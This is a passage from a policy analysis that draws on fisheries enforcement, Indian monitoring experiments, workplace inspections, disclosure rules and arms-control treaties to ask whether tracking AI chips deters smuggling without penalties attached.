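Alaska was one of the four hot spots, although Welch and colleagues describe its fisheries as among the most intensively managed in the world. American trawlers there carry VMS, which they can't legally turn off, so when a captain switches off AIS, rivals can no longer track the vessel but the government still can. Switching off AIS therefore matters much less when the authorities have a second source of tracking data.

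More than 40% of fishing vessels in the study area had at least one suspected AIS switch-off. A regulator could hardly punish them all, but it could use the gaps to decide which vessels to inspect. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with illegal fishing. New Zealand had already prosecuted people involved with the same ship for dumping fish in 2011, but the penalties evidently didn't keep it out of trouble near Argentina.

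The two satellite studies' figures, 3% to 6% and about 75%, differ because they measure different things. Welch and colleagues counted the hours far from land when vessels that used AIS went untracked, while Paolo and colleagues counted vessels near coasts, including the many that never used AIS. Together, the studies suggest that far more fishing goes unseen because vessels never used AIS than because crews turn it off. For now, chips probably also go unmonitored mostly because they were never enrolled, since Nvidia's programme covers only a small share of those it has sold.

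### Frequent inspections and few fines in Scotland

The EU auditors made one of the few direct comparisons between countries that fine offenders and countries that mostly warn them. The four countries followed the same European rules, but each set its own penalties. The table covers 2013 to 2015.

| | Fishing vessels (end of 2015) | Inspections | Share finding a breach | Vessels with more than five breaches |
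|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 9,396 | 23,146 | 20% | 25 (0.3%) |
| France | 6,910 | 39,515 | 4% | 43 (0.6%) |
| Italy | 12,316 | 18,038 | 20% | 72 (0.6%) |
| Scotland | 2,015 | 16,990 | 30% | 169 (8%) |

Spain fined offenders and could double the fine for a repeat offence within three years. Scotland usually issued advisory letters or warnings, even for serious breaches such as fishing in a closed fishery. The European Court of Auditors concluded that Scotland's sanctions deterred less, since its vessels reoffended more despite closer inspection.

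The repeat figures exaggerate the difference. Scottish inspectors made more than eight inspections per vessel over the three years, and Spanish inspectors made about two and a half, too few for a typical Spanish captain to be caught six times. If all Scottish vessels had been equally prone to offend, chance alone would have put about 5% of them over the limit of five, so chance can explain much of the 8%.

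The share of inspections that found a breach is a fairer measure, and Scotland still does worse, at 30% against 20%. That gap may reflect better targeting by Scottish inspectors or a different mix of offences. Even so, it rules out the view that frequent enough inspections make fines unnecessary. Spain's doubled fines for repeat offenders also fit Harrington's model.

The evidence from France and Italy adds little. The French inspection figures include many checks on shops and lorries, and the national authorities did not know how criminal courts dealt with offenders. In Italy, many of the repeat breaches were unrelated to fishing rules.

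The fishing industry association Europêche complained in a 2017 press release that the European Court of Auditors' report failed to reflect improvements in EU fisheries control. The EU nevertheless rewrote its rules in 2023, largely in the direction the auditors had recommended. The new rules extend tracking to almost all fishing vessels, with cheaper devices for small ones, and replace paper logbooks with electronic ones. Some larger vessels that are likely to discard fish illegally will have to carry cameras. The EU also defined serious breaches more precisely, to reduce differences between countries. These changes take effect in stages up to 2030, so it is too early to judge them.

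### Operation Achilles

In November 2012 New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries put cameras on six fishing boats working out of Timaru and Oamaru, with the skippers' consent. It wanted to know how often their nets caught Hector's dolphins, a protected species. When investigators reviewed the footage, they saw crews on five of the six boats throwing back fish that the law required them to land and report.

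The skippers discarded small fish because buyers paid less for them. An earlier operation had found that elephant fish over 50 centimetres sold for NZ$2.65 a kilogram and smaller ones for NZ$1.70. Landing small fish also used up part of a skipper's annual catch allowance. In interviews, the skippers admitted discarding fish and, to varying degrees, knowing that it was illegal.

This is a very clear case of detection without punishment. The crews knew that cameras were filming the deck, so the chance of detection was close to 100%, yet most carried on as before. They seem to have believed that the ministry was interested only in dolphins. Heron, a senior lawyer whom the ministry asked to review the affair, found that officials and skippers remembered the briefings differently and that nobody had written down the permitted uses of the footage. The sample is only six boats, and one crew kept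 all the fish it had to keep.

There was some precedent for the belief that nobody would act. In 2009 a senior manager told staff to take no action over discards that observers had seen during an earlier dolphin programme. The observers had allegedly seen discards on about half of the 42 other vessels involved. The manager seems to have acted in good faith, because the ministry had told the fishermen that the observers were there only for dolphins.

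The investigator recommended prosecution in January 2014. On 29 September a deputy director-general seemed to approve this in an email, but four days later the Director of Compliance decided on warnings instead, and ten people received letters. RNZ (2016) published extracts from the internal emails, including a handwritten note in which the Director concluded that prosecuting carried too many risks.

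Officials gave several reasons, some better than others:

- The skippers had volunteered to carry cameras, and punishing them would have favoured those who refused.
- Courts might have excluded the footage or discharged the defendants without conviction.
- Prosecutions could have turned the industry against a much larger camera programme that the ministry was planning.
- A trial would have exposed the ministry's earlier tolerance of discarding.
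- A conviction would have cost each owner his boat, unless the court found special reasons to spare it.

Heron rejected embarrassment as a legitimate reason not to prosecute and called the decision process flawed, confused and badly documented. He thought there was enough evidence to prosecute, but that the decision not to was still "understandable and available in the circumstances". The head of the Ministry for Primary Industries called the way officials had made the decision "regrettable" in *MPI accepts findings of independent review into fisheries compliance operations*. The two-year time limit for charges had long passed.

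The maximum fine was NZ$250,000, and offenders could also lose their boats. In the deterrence formula, the threat of losing a boat made the sanction (F) very large, which seems to have reduced the chance that detection would lead to any sanction at all (q). A modest fixed fine for each unreported bin of fish might have deterred more, because an official could have imposed it without ruining anyone.

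The rule itself was also a problem, because regulators are unlikely to enforce a rule that would put much of an industry out of business. The Director of Fisheries Management estimated that ending all discarding would do this to over half of the inshore fleet, since the boats lacked allowances for all the fish they caught by accident.

Heron also reviewed a case in which a warning did work. In 2003 inspectors found that the way a large fishing company weighed cartons understated its catch by 0.6% to 1.9%. Because of errors in the investigation, the ministry sent a warning letter instead of prosecuting, and the company changed its method. The company had little to gain from the practice, the rule had been unclear, and it expected to deal with the ministry for years. For the Timaru skippers, by contrast, throwing back small fish was part of how they made a living. A neocloud that files its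 reports late is in much the same position as the company.

New Zealand later made cameras compulsory on many inshore boats, and officials can use the footage in court. Early government figures showed that reported discards rose by almost half on the first boats fitted with cameras, probably because fishermen were recording more of their discards rather than throwing back more fish.

### Indonesia sinks boats

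Indonesia went to the other extreme. After Susi Pudjiastuti became fisheries minister in October 2014, the authorities seized foreign boats they caught fishing illegally, removed the crews and sank the boats, often with explosives and in front of television cameras. They sank more than 500 boats over five years.

*Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral et al., 2018) measured the effect using vessel tracks and satellite images of boats' lights at night. Foreign fishing fell by more than 90% and total fishing by at least 25%. The paper's model projected that, if Indonesia also limited fishing by its own fleet, catches could eventually rise by 14% and profits by 12%.

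The sinkings were not the only reason fishing fell. In November 2014 the government also stopped licensing vessels built abroad, including more than a thousand large ones that had been fishing legally under the Indonesian flag, and banned transshipment at sea. Restrictions on trawling and cuts to fuel subsidies followed within months. All of these measures would have reduced fishing even without the sinkings. The ban on foreign-built vessels was probably the most important for the largest boats, and it needed very little detection because officials only had to refuse licences and big vessels tied up in harbour are easy to see.

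Still, foreign crews largely left Indonesian waters even though patrols can have seen only a small part of an archipelago with thousands of islands. In Timaru, cameras recorded nearly everything on deck, and most of the New Zealand crews carried on discarding fish.

Indonesia could do this because the boats were within its reach and their owners were mostly foreigners, who couldn't vote there and had little public sympathy. BIS, by contrast, can't reach servers in Shenzhen.

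### Warning cards and port inspections

Under the law of the sea, the country whose flag a ship flies has the main responsibility for controlling it. Owners can choose a country with lax oversight, and many illegal fishing vessels are registered in countries that show little interest in what they do. Since 2010 the EU has pressured such governments through their access to its seafood market, one of the world's largest.

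The Commission begins with informal talks. If they fail, it issues a "yellow card", a formal warning that lists problems to fix. A government that doesn't fix them can get a "red card", after which EU countries refuse fish caught by its vessels. Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, required VMS on larger vessels and set up centres to check boats as they entered and left port. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019.

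The threat works best on countries that sell a lot of fish to Europe and worry about losing the trade. Cambodia, which had little trade to lose, has been under a red card since 2014 without much sign of reform. The EU's own member states also have to enforce the rules. A later audit found that they apply checks and sanctions unevenly and that illegal fish still reach consumers, EUbusiness reported.

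Port inspections put pressure on the individual vessel. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty in force since 2016, a foreign fishing vessel must request permission before entering a port. If inspectors find good evidence of illegal fishing, the port can stop the vessel from landing its catch, refuelling or getting repairs. It can do this without a conviction of the owner or help from the flag state. Because the catch loses value every day, this may deter a captain more than a fine two years later.

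Welch and colleagues suggested using their predictions of where vessels stop transmitting to choose which ones to inspect in port. Vessels can avoid these inspections by transferring their catch to a cargo ship at sea or sailing to a port with laxer checks. Port controls therefore also need rules on transfers at sea, and enough participating countries to make sailing to a lax port expensive.

### Two studies of fishing in protected areas

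In July 2025, *Science* published two satellite studies of marine protected areas whose findings could seem contradictory. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor et al.) reported an average of one industrial fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin et al.) reported industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the areas examined. About two-thirds of those vessels were not broadcasting AIS.

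The two studies differ mainly in which areas they covered. Raynor and colleagues studied about 1,400 areas whose rules ban industrial fishing. Seguin and colleagues studied about 6,000 coastal areas under all kinds of protection, including many where trawling is legal, especially in Europe.

The two studies also counted differently. If satellites saw one vessel on average in a reserve of 20,000 square kilometres, Seguin and colleagues would correctly include the reserve in the 47%, and Raynor and colleagues would also be correct to call it nearly empty.

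Strict bans may work, since a complete ban is easier to enforce than a partial one. Any vessel towing a net inside the line is breaking the rules, so inspectors don't have to measure its fish. But governments also like to create strict reserves in remote places where few people fished anyway, because that upsets fewer voters. To separate the effect of the ban from the effect of location, researchers would need to compare fishing before and after each ban and know how often anyone patrolled. Neither headline figure can show what tracking achieves without penalties.

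### How far chips resemble fishing boats

| | Industrial fishing vessels | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Roughly 27,000 to 31,000 in mapped waters at any moment | About 3.76 million data-centre GPUs shipped by Nvidia in 2023 alone |
| Visible from space | Usually, if longer than about 25 metres | No, although large data centres are |
| Registered owner | Usually, with a flag and a name on the hull | A serial number, but no public register |
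| Has to return somewhere | Yes, to sell fish, refuel and get repairs | No |
| Value | Often more than $1 million, and the owner's main asset | About $31,000 a chip or $250,000 a server, and meant for resale |
| State backing for evasion | Varies, but flag states have a legal duty to control their ships | China doesn't treat resale of restricted chips as an offence |

Most of these differences make chips harder to control. Visibility may matter most for measuring success. Paolo and colleagues could count the vessels outside the tracking system because radar detects ships whether or not they take part in it. Nobody can do the same for servers in a windowless building, so even the people running a successful chip programme might not know what share of chips they were missing.

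The threat of seizure also deters a boat owner more than a smuggler. Suppose a flagrant violator makes $15,000 on an illegal trip, in line with the American figures that Kuperan and Sutinen cite, and his boat is worth $1 million. The trip isn't worth the risk if the chance of losing the boat exceeds about 1.5%. The smuggler in the earlier example makes $100,000 on a server worth $250,000. If his only risk is that officials seize the server before he is paid, smuggling stays profitable on average until the chance of seizure reaches about 29%. This is one reason Indonesia's patrols could have a large effect without catching most offenders.

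Chips have no real equivalent of a port. They break down, but in the fleet that Avellar described, staff replaced only about 0.45% of GPUs a year. At that rate, a stolen cluster of 1,000 chips would lose fewer than 25 in five years if a supplier refused all repairs. The closest equivalent to a port call is the next purchase, when a supplier can ask about the last batch, but a buyer who already has enough chips never has to buy more.

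Europe can use market pressure to punish illegal fishing because it buys the fish. In the chip trade, the country that objects is the seller, and the final buyer is in a country that wants the chips. The United States can still slow export licences for Malaysia or Singapore, which would work somewhat like a yellow card. This threat is much weaker against China, because the United States already withholds the best chips from it.

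## Experiments on monitoring with and without consequences

Fishing fleets differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure how much of Scotland's poor record comes from its mild penalties. Experiments reduce this problem by choosing at random who gets monitored, so the monitored and unmonitored groups should otherwise be alike. The ideal experiment on chips, which nobody has run, would give some cloud companies a tracker, others a tracker plus a fine for going silent, and the rest neither. Four studies of nurses, doctors and factories in India come fairly close. In each, for at least part of the time, the authorities had no power to penalise what the monitoring revealed or rarely did so.

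### Penalties that lapsed

In Udaipur, a rural district of Rajasthan, government nurses staff small health posts called subcentres. A 2003 survey found that the subcentres were closed 56% of the time they should have been open, and the nurse was working elsewhere nearby in only 12% of those cases. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster tested a remedy with the district administration and Seva Mandir, a local charity (*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, 2008). Seva Mandir installed password-protected time and date stamping machines, which nurses had to use three times a day to stamp a register on the wall.

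One trial covered subcentres with a single nurse. Seva Mandir monitored 33 of them every Monday and left 39 unmonitored as a comparison. The other trial covered subcentres with two nurses. Seva Mandir monitored the more recently hired nurse three days a week at 16 of these and left 12 unmonitored.

In February 2006 the district's chief health officer announced penalties for the monitored nurses. Nurses absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for those absences, and they would be suspended if it happened in a second month. This was fairly lenient, since a single nurse could miss two Mondays out of four without losing pay.

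The scheme worked at first, but its effect faded. On unannounced visits between May and October 2006, researchers found the single nurse present on 59% of monitored Mondays, compared with 30% in the comparison group. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. In subcentres with two nurses, the gap averaged about 14 percentage points over the whole period but had nearly vanished by the end. The trials were small, so the size of the early gain is uncertain. For single nurses, the early gap was 28 points after adjusting for the day of the visit, with a standard error of 15.

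The clocks were still in use when attendance fell, yet recorded absences hardly rose. Instead, records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly away on a survey or immunisation work, and more days lost to "machine problems". Only officials at the health centre that supervised a nurse could approve her exempt days, and they also paid her salary. Because so many absences were excused, few nurses exceeded the 50% absence limit, and officials penalised very few of them. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the health administration had undermined its own scheme. Nurses were pressing officials to end it, and excusing absences was less embarrassing than cancelling a rule that asked people to come to work half the time.

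The chance that detection leads to a sanction (q in the deterrence formula) fell almost to zero, although the sanction officially remained in place. The timing of this lapse wasn't randomized, and monitoring was also deteriorating as clocks broke, so the effect of the lapse can't be fully isolated. Because the clocks and the penalties were introduced at about the same time, the early improvement can't be attributed to the clocks alone.

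Seva Mandir had earlier halved a 40% absence rate among teachers in its own schools by monitoring them strictly and tying their pay to attendance. It could act on those records itself, whereas it passed the nurses' records to officials who would have to face the nurses' complaints. A chip programme could fail in the same way if the person who accepts the excuse "the server is out for repair" every month is an account manager who hopes to sell that customer more chips.

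### Attendance data that nobody used

The state of Karnataka monitored health workers' attendance, but the penalties it had planned never started. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) studied fingerprint readers that the state government had decided to install in rural health centres. The researchers randomly chose 140 of 322 centres to receive the devices. Staff scanned a thumb on arriving and leaving, and a mobile phone sent the records to the state capital. The government planned to deduct unauthorised absences from each person's paid leave, as its rules had long allowed.

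Deducting even one day of the more valuable kind of leave required two written notices, two chances for the employee to reply, a decision by the local health officer, approval from a director in the capital and action by a separate accounting department. Officials essentially never made these deductions. Near the end of the trial, 7% of the doctors in charge of monitored centres had sent any of their staff a formal notice in the previous three months, compared with 9% in the other centres. Dhaliwal and Hanna wrote that the programme increased monitoring but "did not change the probability of penalty". The trial is therefore close to a pure test of monitoring without penalties.

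Monitoring still had some effect. In the comparison centres, researchers making surprise visits found nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists present 40% of the time. The readers raised this by about 7 percentage points. Doctors were present 31% of the time without the readers, which had no detectable effect on their attendance. The largest improvement came in the morning, and nurses said they had started catching earlier buses. Much of the gain may therefore have come from staff being late less often, which fits the prediction that monitoring without sanctions reduces small lapses more than deliberate ones.

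Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that stigma explains some of the difference between nurses and doctors. Local health officers expected doctors to be present about 16 days a month and nurses 23 or 24, so a missing nurse made a worse impression. The share of time with at least one doctor or nurse present also did not rise, so the nurses' extra hours seem to have fallen mostly when the doctor was there to notice.

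Some staff may also have expected the penalties to come. The government had announced what the readers were for and had promised awards for good attendance, though it never used the data to give them out. Staff would have needed time to learn that the monitoring had no consequences. The effect was fairly steady for ten months and then appeared to shrink in the last round of visits, although the data can't rule out that it stayed constant. By then the government was losing interest in the pilot and the researchers were giving it less support, so it is hard to tell whether any decline came from this neglect or from staff learning that there were no penalties.

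Monitored staff may also have compensated themselves in ways that the readers didn't measure. Near the monitored centres, the share of babies with low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 18%, but women paid more for deliveries and knew less about the state payments they were entitled to. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff were charging extra or keeping part of those payments. Similarly, a neocloud under pressure to report where its chips are might do so carefully but put less effort into checking its customers, which location signals don't measure.

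The government chose not to extend the programme. J-PAL, the research network that Dhaliwal directed, presents this in *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* as a decision that saved taxpayers millions of dollars, since doctors' attendance had not improved. That seems to undervalue the fingerprint readers a little, given the better results for nurses and babies.

Officials spared doctors because they feared that strict enforcement would drive more of them away. A fifth of the centres already had an unfilled post for a doctor, and private hospitals paid better. Officials worried less about losing nurses, most of whom preferred government jobs. If Nvidia or BIS behaves the same way, small neoclouds with nowhere else to buy chips will face the strictest treatment, and large customers who could turn to another supplier will get exemptions.

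### More inspections of polluting factories

Health workers might respond to embarrassment more than companies do, so evidence from factories is more relevant to the chip trade. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, an Indian environmental regulator. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a random set of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The paper reports that the regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and cite them for violations, but the plants complied only slightly more than before.

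Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year. In their simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

The regulator's approach to punishment helps to explain why. It could impose severe sanctions, up to closing a plant, but usually kept them for the worst offenders. Inspectors who visit plants at random mostly find routine violations, for which a plant could expect little more than a citation. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. The experiment therefore raised the chance of detection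 (p) mainly for plants whose chance of a real sanction (q) was low, which the formula predicts will achieve little.

If BIS punishes only serious diversion, the Gujarat results suggest that it should make most of its visits to suspicious sites and also visit a small random sample of sites to measure how many chips are missing. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

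### The same monitors before and after payments

Some of the same researchers later worked with the regulator on monitors that continuously measure the particles leaving a factory's chimney. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier randomised trial tested these monitors on their own and found no effect on emissions. The regulator received far more information than it had from occasional visits. But Indian rules allowed it to penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person, so a bad reading could lead only to a visit.

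The factory case may be the closest parallel to a compulsory chip tracker without penalties. Health workers in Karnataka had been told to expect deductions, and coming to work on time meant taking an earlier bus. Factories had to spend money to pollute less, and the law said the readings couldn't be used against them. These differences could explain why the results differed.

In 2019 the regulator attached payments to the readings. It took 318 large coal-burning plants around the city of Surat, all of which had to install monitors, and randomly moved 162 of them into a market for pollution permits. The other 156 stayed under the old rules. The comparison is therefore between two sets of rules that used the same equipment. The market worked as follows:

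1. The regulator capped the total weight of particles that the 162 plants could emit in each period of four to six weeks.
2. It issued permits for one kilogram each, giving 80% of them to the plants free and auctioning the rest. Plants could then trade.
3. Each plant paid a deposit in advance, which for most was 200,000 rupees (a little under $3,000).
4. After each period, plants had a week to buy any permits they lacked. The regulator then took 200 rupees from the deposit for every kilogram without a permit, and the plant had to top the deposit up.

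Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees, so ignoring the rule cost at least 12 times as much as obeying it. The fine was also calculated arithmetically, so no official had to decide whether a violation was serious enough to punish.

Two plants had too few permits in the first period. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, so it owed 200 rupees for each of the remaining 3,260 kilograms, or 652,000 rupees. It had not paid its deposit either, and the regulator closed it. The plant paid and reopened two weeks later. Over the whole experiment, plants held enough permits in 99% of cases, and their emissions were 20% to 30% lower than those of plants outside the market.

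This result can't be attributed to fines alone, because the market changed several things at once. Plants that found it expensive to cut pollution could buy permits from others, which made compliance cheaper. The cap turned out stricter than the old limits, and the regulator tightened it further, from 280 to 170 tons a month. The 99% figure also isn't directly comparable with the 66% of these plants that had met the old standard, because the old standard limited the concentration of smoke, while the market required plants to hold enough permits. The researchers also helped write the rules and sat on the committee that oversaw the market, so enforcement may have been better than an ordinary agency would manage.

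Even with those reservations, a scheme based on monitors that had changed nothing by themselves reduced pollution substantially. The regulator had always been able to close plants, but it had done so rarely and unpredictably. The fine was a milder penalty, but it worked better because plants could be nearly certain of paying it. New Zealand's officials, by contrast, had hesitated to use a penalty that would have taken away skippers' boats.

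### What happened when the monitors went silent

The experiments also tested different ways of handling missing readings, mostly by accident. In Rajasthan, a nurse whose clock broke went unmonitored until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced it. The repairer had to meet her at the subcentre, so she could prolong the gap by staying away. Banerjee and colleagues report that some clocks looked as if someone had hurled them into a wall. In September 2007 the charity changed the rule, and nurses had to bring a broken clock to a nearby office and collect it within three days. Chip monitoring should have a similar rule, requiring a company that says a server can't connect to act on the problem by a fixed date.

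Karnataka's system was working on only 66% of surprise visits. When it wasn't, the phone was often missing or had no charge. The government had offered one person at each centre 500 rupees a month to look after the equipment, minus 50 for each day it was out of order. In the first year, the government paid everyone in full regardless of how often the equipment was out of order.

The records that did exist were also unreliable. In 43% of cases where researchers found a monitored employee at work, the system had no fingerprint from that person for the day. In about 7% of cases where the employee was absent, it showed at least five and a half hours of attendance. If officials had docked leave for every missing fingerprint, they would have punished many people who had come to work. Officials were reluctant to use the data partly for political reasons, but better data might have removed one excuse.

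When a plant in Surat's pollution market failed to send readings, the market's rules filled the gap with an estimate. The estimate became more punitive as the share of missing data grew, so the plant had to buy more permits. The regulator didn't have to find out why a monitor had stopped, and a plant gained nothing by breaking one. Plants in the market sent readings more reliably than plants outside it throughout the experiment, although the gap had nearly closed by the end.

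This was unfair to some plants. When the market reopened after the Covid lockdown, 37 plants would have been in breach, many of them because the system assumed they were polluting heavily when they were still closed. They petitioned the regulator, which accepted their argument and gave them extra permits. An automatic charge needs an appeal process like this, though Rajasthan shows the risk of having appeals heard by people who want the scheme to end.

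A chip programme could copy the deposit and the charge for silence. A neocloud might pay a deposit for each server and lose a little of it for every day of unexplained silence after the first 30. The programme would already hold the money, which solves Shavell's problem of offenders who can't pay.

The difficulty is that the deposit must be large to deter smugglers. The smuggler in the earlier example gains $100,000 on each server. If there is an 80% chance that he forfeits the deposit, it has to exceed $125,000 to deter him, about half the price of the server. An honest neocloud with 1,000 servers would have $125 million tied up in deposits. A $5,000 deposit would be much easier to accept and might well persuade careless companies to fix their firewalls, but it would be a minor expense for a smuggler.

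### Workplace inspections with and without fines

None of these experiments randomly assigned fines to offenders whom inspectors had already caught, which would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of detection. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland et al., 2012) compares inspections with and without fines, though not by random assignment, using data on Pennsylvania factories from 1998 to 2005. OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, can fine employers for workplace hazards. After inspections that led to a fine, injuries fell by an average of 19% to 24% a year for two years. The study found no such fall after inspections without a fine.

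This comparison may not show that fines are what matters, because inspectors fine factories where they find something wrong. A factory that escapes a fine may have had few hazards to fix, in which case its injury rate would probably have stayed the same whether or not it was fined. The comparison could therefore reflect how dangerous the factories were to begin with.

The timing of fines can also make them look more effective than they are. Suppose a factory that normally has 10 injuries a year has 14 in an unlucky year. A worker complains, and an inspector comes and imposes a fine. The next year the factory has 10 injuries again, a fall of 29% that would have happened without the fine. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing the factory with similar ones that had an equally bad year, but they seldom know everything the inspector saw. Fines can also look less effective than they are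 if inspectors impose them on factories whose safety is getting steadily worse.

The effect was also absent in workplaces with fewer than 20 employees or more than 250. Perhaps small firms lacked the staff to act on a citation and the fine was too small to matter to large ones, but this kind of study can't establish the reason.

California provides a cleaner test of the inspections themselves, because its safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, found about 9% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces than at similar ones. Fines were not random, because they depended on what the inspector found. The study is therefore good evidence that inspections backed by possible fines reduce injuries, but it doesn't show what inspections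 would do without possible fines.

An agency could cheaply test whether fines prevent repeat minor offences better than warnings do. If BIS had a fixed penalty for late location reports, it could fine a random half of first-time offenders, warn the rest, and compare how many in each group were late again. Lawyers might object to treating identical offences differently, but officials who use their discretion already do that, without learning whether fines work better.

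### Publicity as a substitute

An agency that can't fine a company might still be able to put pressure on it by publicizing its violations. Some evidence for this comes from American water suppliers. A 1998 federal rule required them to send customers an annual report on their water quality, including any violations of health standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The rule reduced violations by 30% to 44% among the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report directly to customers.

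The study isn't an experiment, and large suppliers may have been improving for other reasons. Suppliers also test their own water, so part of the fall could reflect changes in testing. Regulators could penalise violations before and after 1998, so the study measures what publicity adds to existing enforcement.

Households generally can't change their water supplier, so the fear of losing customers is unlikely to explain much of the result. However, towns own many of the suppliers in Massachusetts, and residents can complain to elected officials or vote them out. Publicity can work even when customers can't leave, if the audience has another way to put pressure on the organisation.

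*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) separated the effect of publicity from the effect of fines. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had been fined similar amounts, but only those above it were likely to appear in the local news. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

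That is a large effect for a page of text, but every press release announced a substantial fine. Other employers learned that a neighbour had been shamed and that OSHA was inspecting firms like theirs and fining them heavily. A press release reporting a violation without consequences might have the opposite effect, because the honest companies in Kuperan and Sutinen's account would learn that others were breaking the rules unpunished.

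The best-known evidence for publishing inspection results has not held up well. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade, usually an A, B or C, where customers could see it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Many writers on regulation took this as proof that disclosure protects the public.

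*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the illness figures with more hospital data and a better method. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so admissions would have fallen as the outbreak ended, with or without grades. Other southern counties that had not changed their restaurant grading showed the same apparent improvement. The 20% figure therefore can't be attributed to the grades.

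The reanalysis removes the evidence that fewer people fell ill, though it doesn't show that diners ignored the grades. Higher inspection scores are a poor substitute for that evidence, because an inspector who knows that 90 points earns an A and 89 a B may be tempted to find the extra point. A published measure has to track the harm that people care about. If Nvidia gave enrolled neoclouds a public badge, customers would learn that a company had installed Fleet Intelligence, but not whether all its chips were still in the building.

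### Who could punish a company by walking away

These cases suggest that publicity changes behaviour when some audience learns of the breach, cares about it, and can withdraw something the offender values. If any of these conditions is missing, there is little reason to expect an effect. Companies that handle AI chips differ a good deal in whether they face such an audience.

| | Who might learn of a breach | Who would care | What they could withdraw |
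|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Customers, lenders, suppliers and the host government, if someone publishes its name | Suppliers and lenders with business in the United States, and customers worried about losing service | New chips, loans, contracts and permits |
| Reseller | Mainly the server makers and distributors it buys from | Suppliers that could face penalties themselves | The next shipment |
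| Shell company | Investigators and journalists, often after it has closed | Almost nobody it deals with | Very little |

An established cloud company has the most to lose from being publicly named. It needs new chips every few years and usually borrows to buy them, and a bank may not lend against hardware that could soon be cut off from support. But publicity can also bring in business. A Chinese developer looking for restricted chips could use it to find a neocloud in Johor that doesn't vet its customers. If such customers provide most of a company's revenue, naming it could partly advertise its services, unless suppliers act on the same information.

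Only companies further up the supply chain can put pressure on a reseller, because the final buyer in Shenzhen wants the servers and won't object to how they arrived. Gigabyte, for example, threatened to stop supplying its Malaysian customer after a news report. But the customer's name remained private, so other server makers didn't know which buyer to refuse. A confidential warning shared among suppliers might work better against resellers than a press release, and would do less damage if the suspicion proved wrong.

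Mistakes matter because publicity is effectively a punishment. A neocloud wrongly accused of smuggling could lose its financing in a week, well before anyone discovered that a misconfigured firewall had kept its chips from reporting. An agency that names companies whose chips aren't reporting therefore needs evidence about as strong as it would need for a fine. It would be safer to publish plain facts, such as which companies have missed a reporting deadline by 60 days, after giving those companies a chance to respond.

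Shell companies have no reputation to protect, but the people and firms they rely on have more to lose. A shell needs a director, a bank account, an address and a freight company, and the providers may have other clients who would object to the association. BIS used this idea in 2024, when it added eight addresses in Hong Kong to the Entity List because so many suspect companies had used them. A new shell at one of those addresses is suspect from the start, which gives the landlord a reason to ask what tenants do.

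## Treaties that monitor states but cannot punish them

A chip smuggler is nearly always subject to some government's criminal law, even if that government doesn't pursue him. But no police force can arrest a state for breaking a treaty, and an international court can usually hear the case only if the states involved have consented. States still sign treaties that let outsiders inspect them, and they often comply. Researchers disagree about how much the lack of penalties matters.

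### Managing breaches or punishing them

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments rarely set out to break treaties. They more often fall short because the wording is vague, because they lack the staff or money to do what they promised, or because large changes take time. One example in the paper is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the members had fully reported their annual use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without help. Fines would have achieved little, as with the Czech data centres.

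Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred managing compliance to punishing breaches, because they considered punishment costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They argued that treaty members should clarify the rules, help states that struggle to comply, and keep talking. Members should also tolerate some breaches, as police do with drivers slightly over the speed limit.

Management can sometimes deal with a deliberate breach too. The Soviet Union's 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country, but the Soviets built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border. The United States raised the matter for years and made resolving it a condition for progress on new arms agreements. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Nobody imposed a penalty, but the threat to hold up the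 next treaty was a consequence of the breach.

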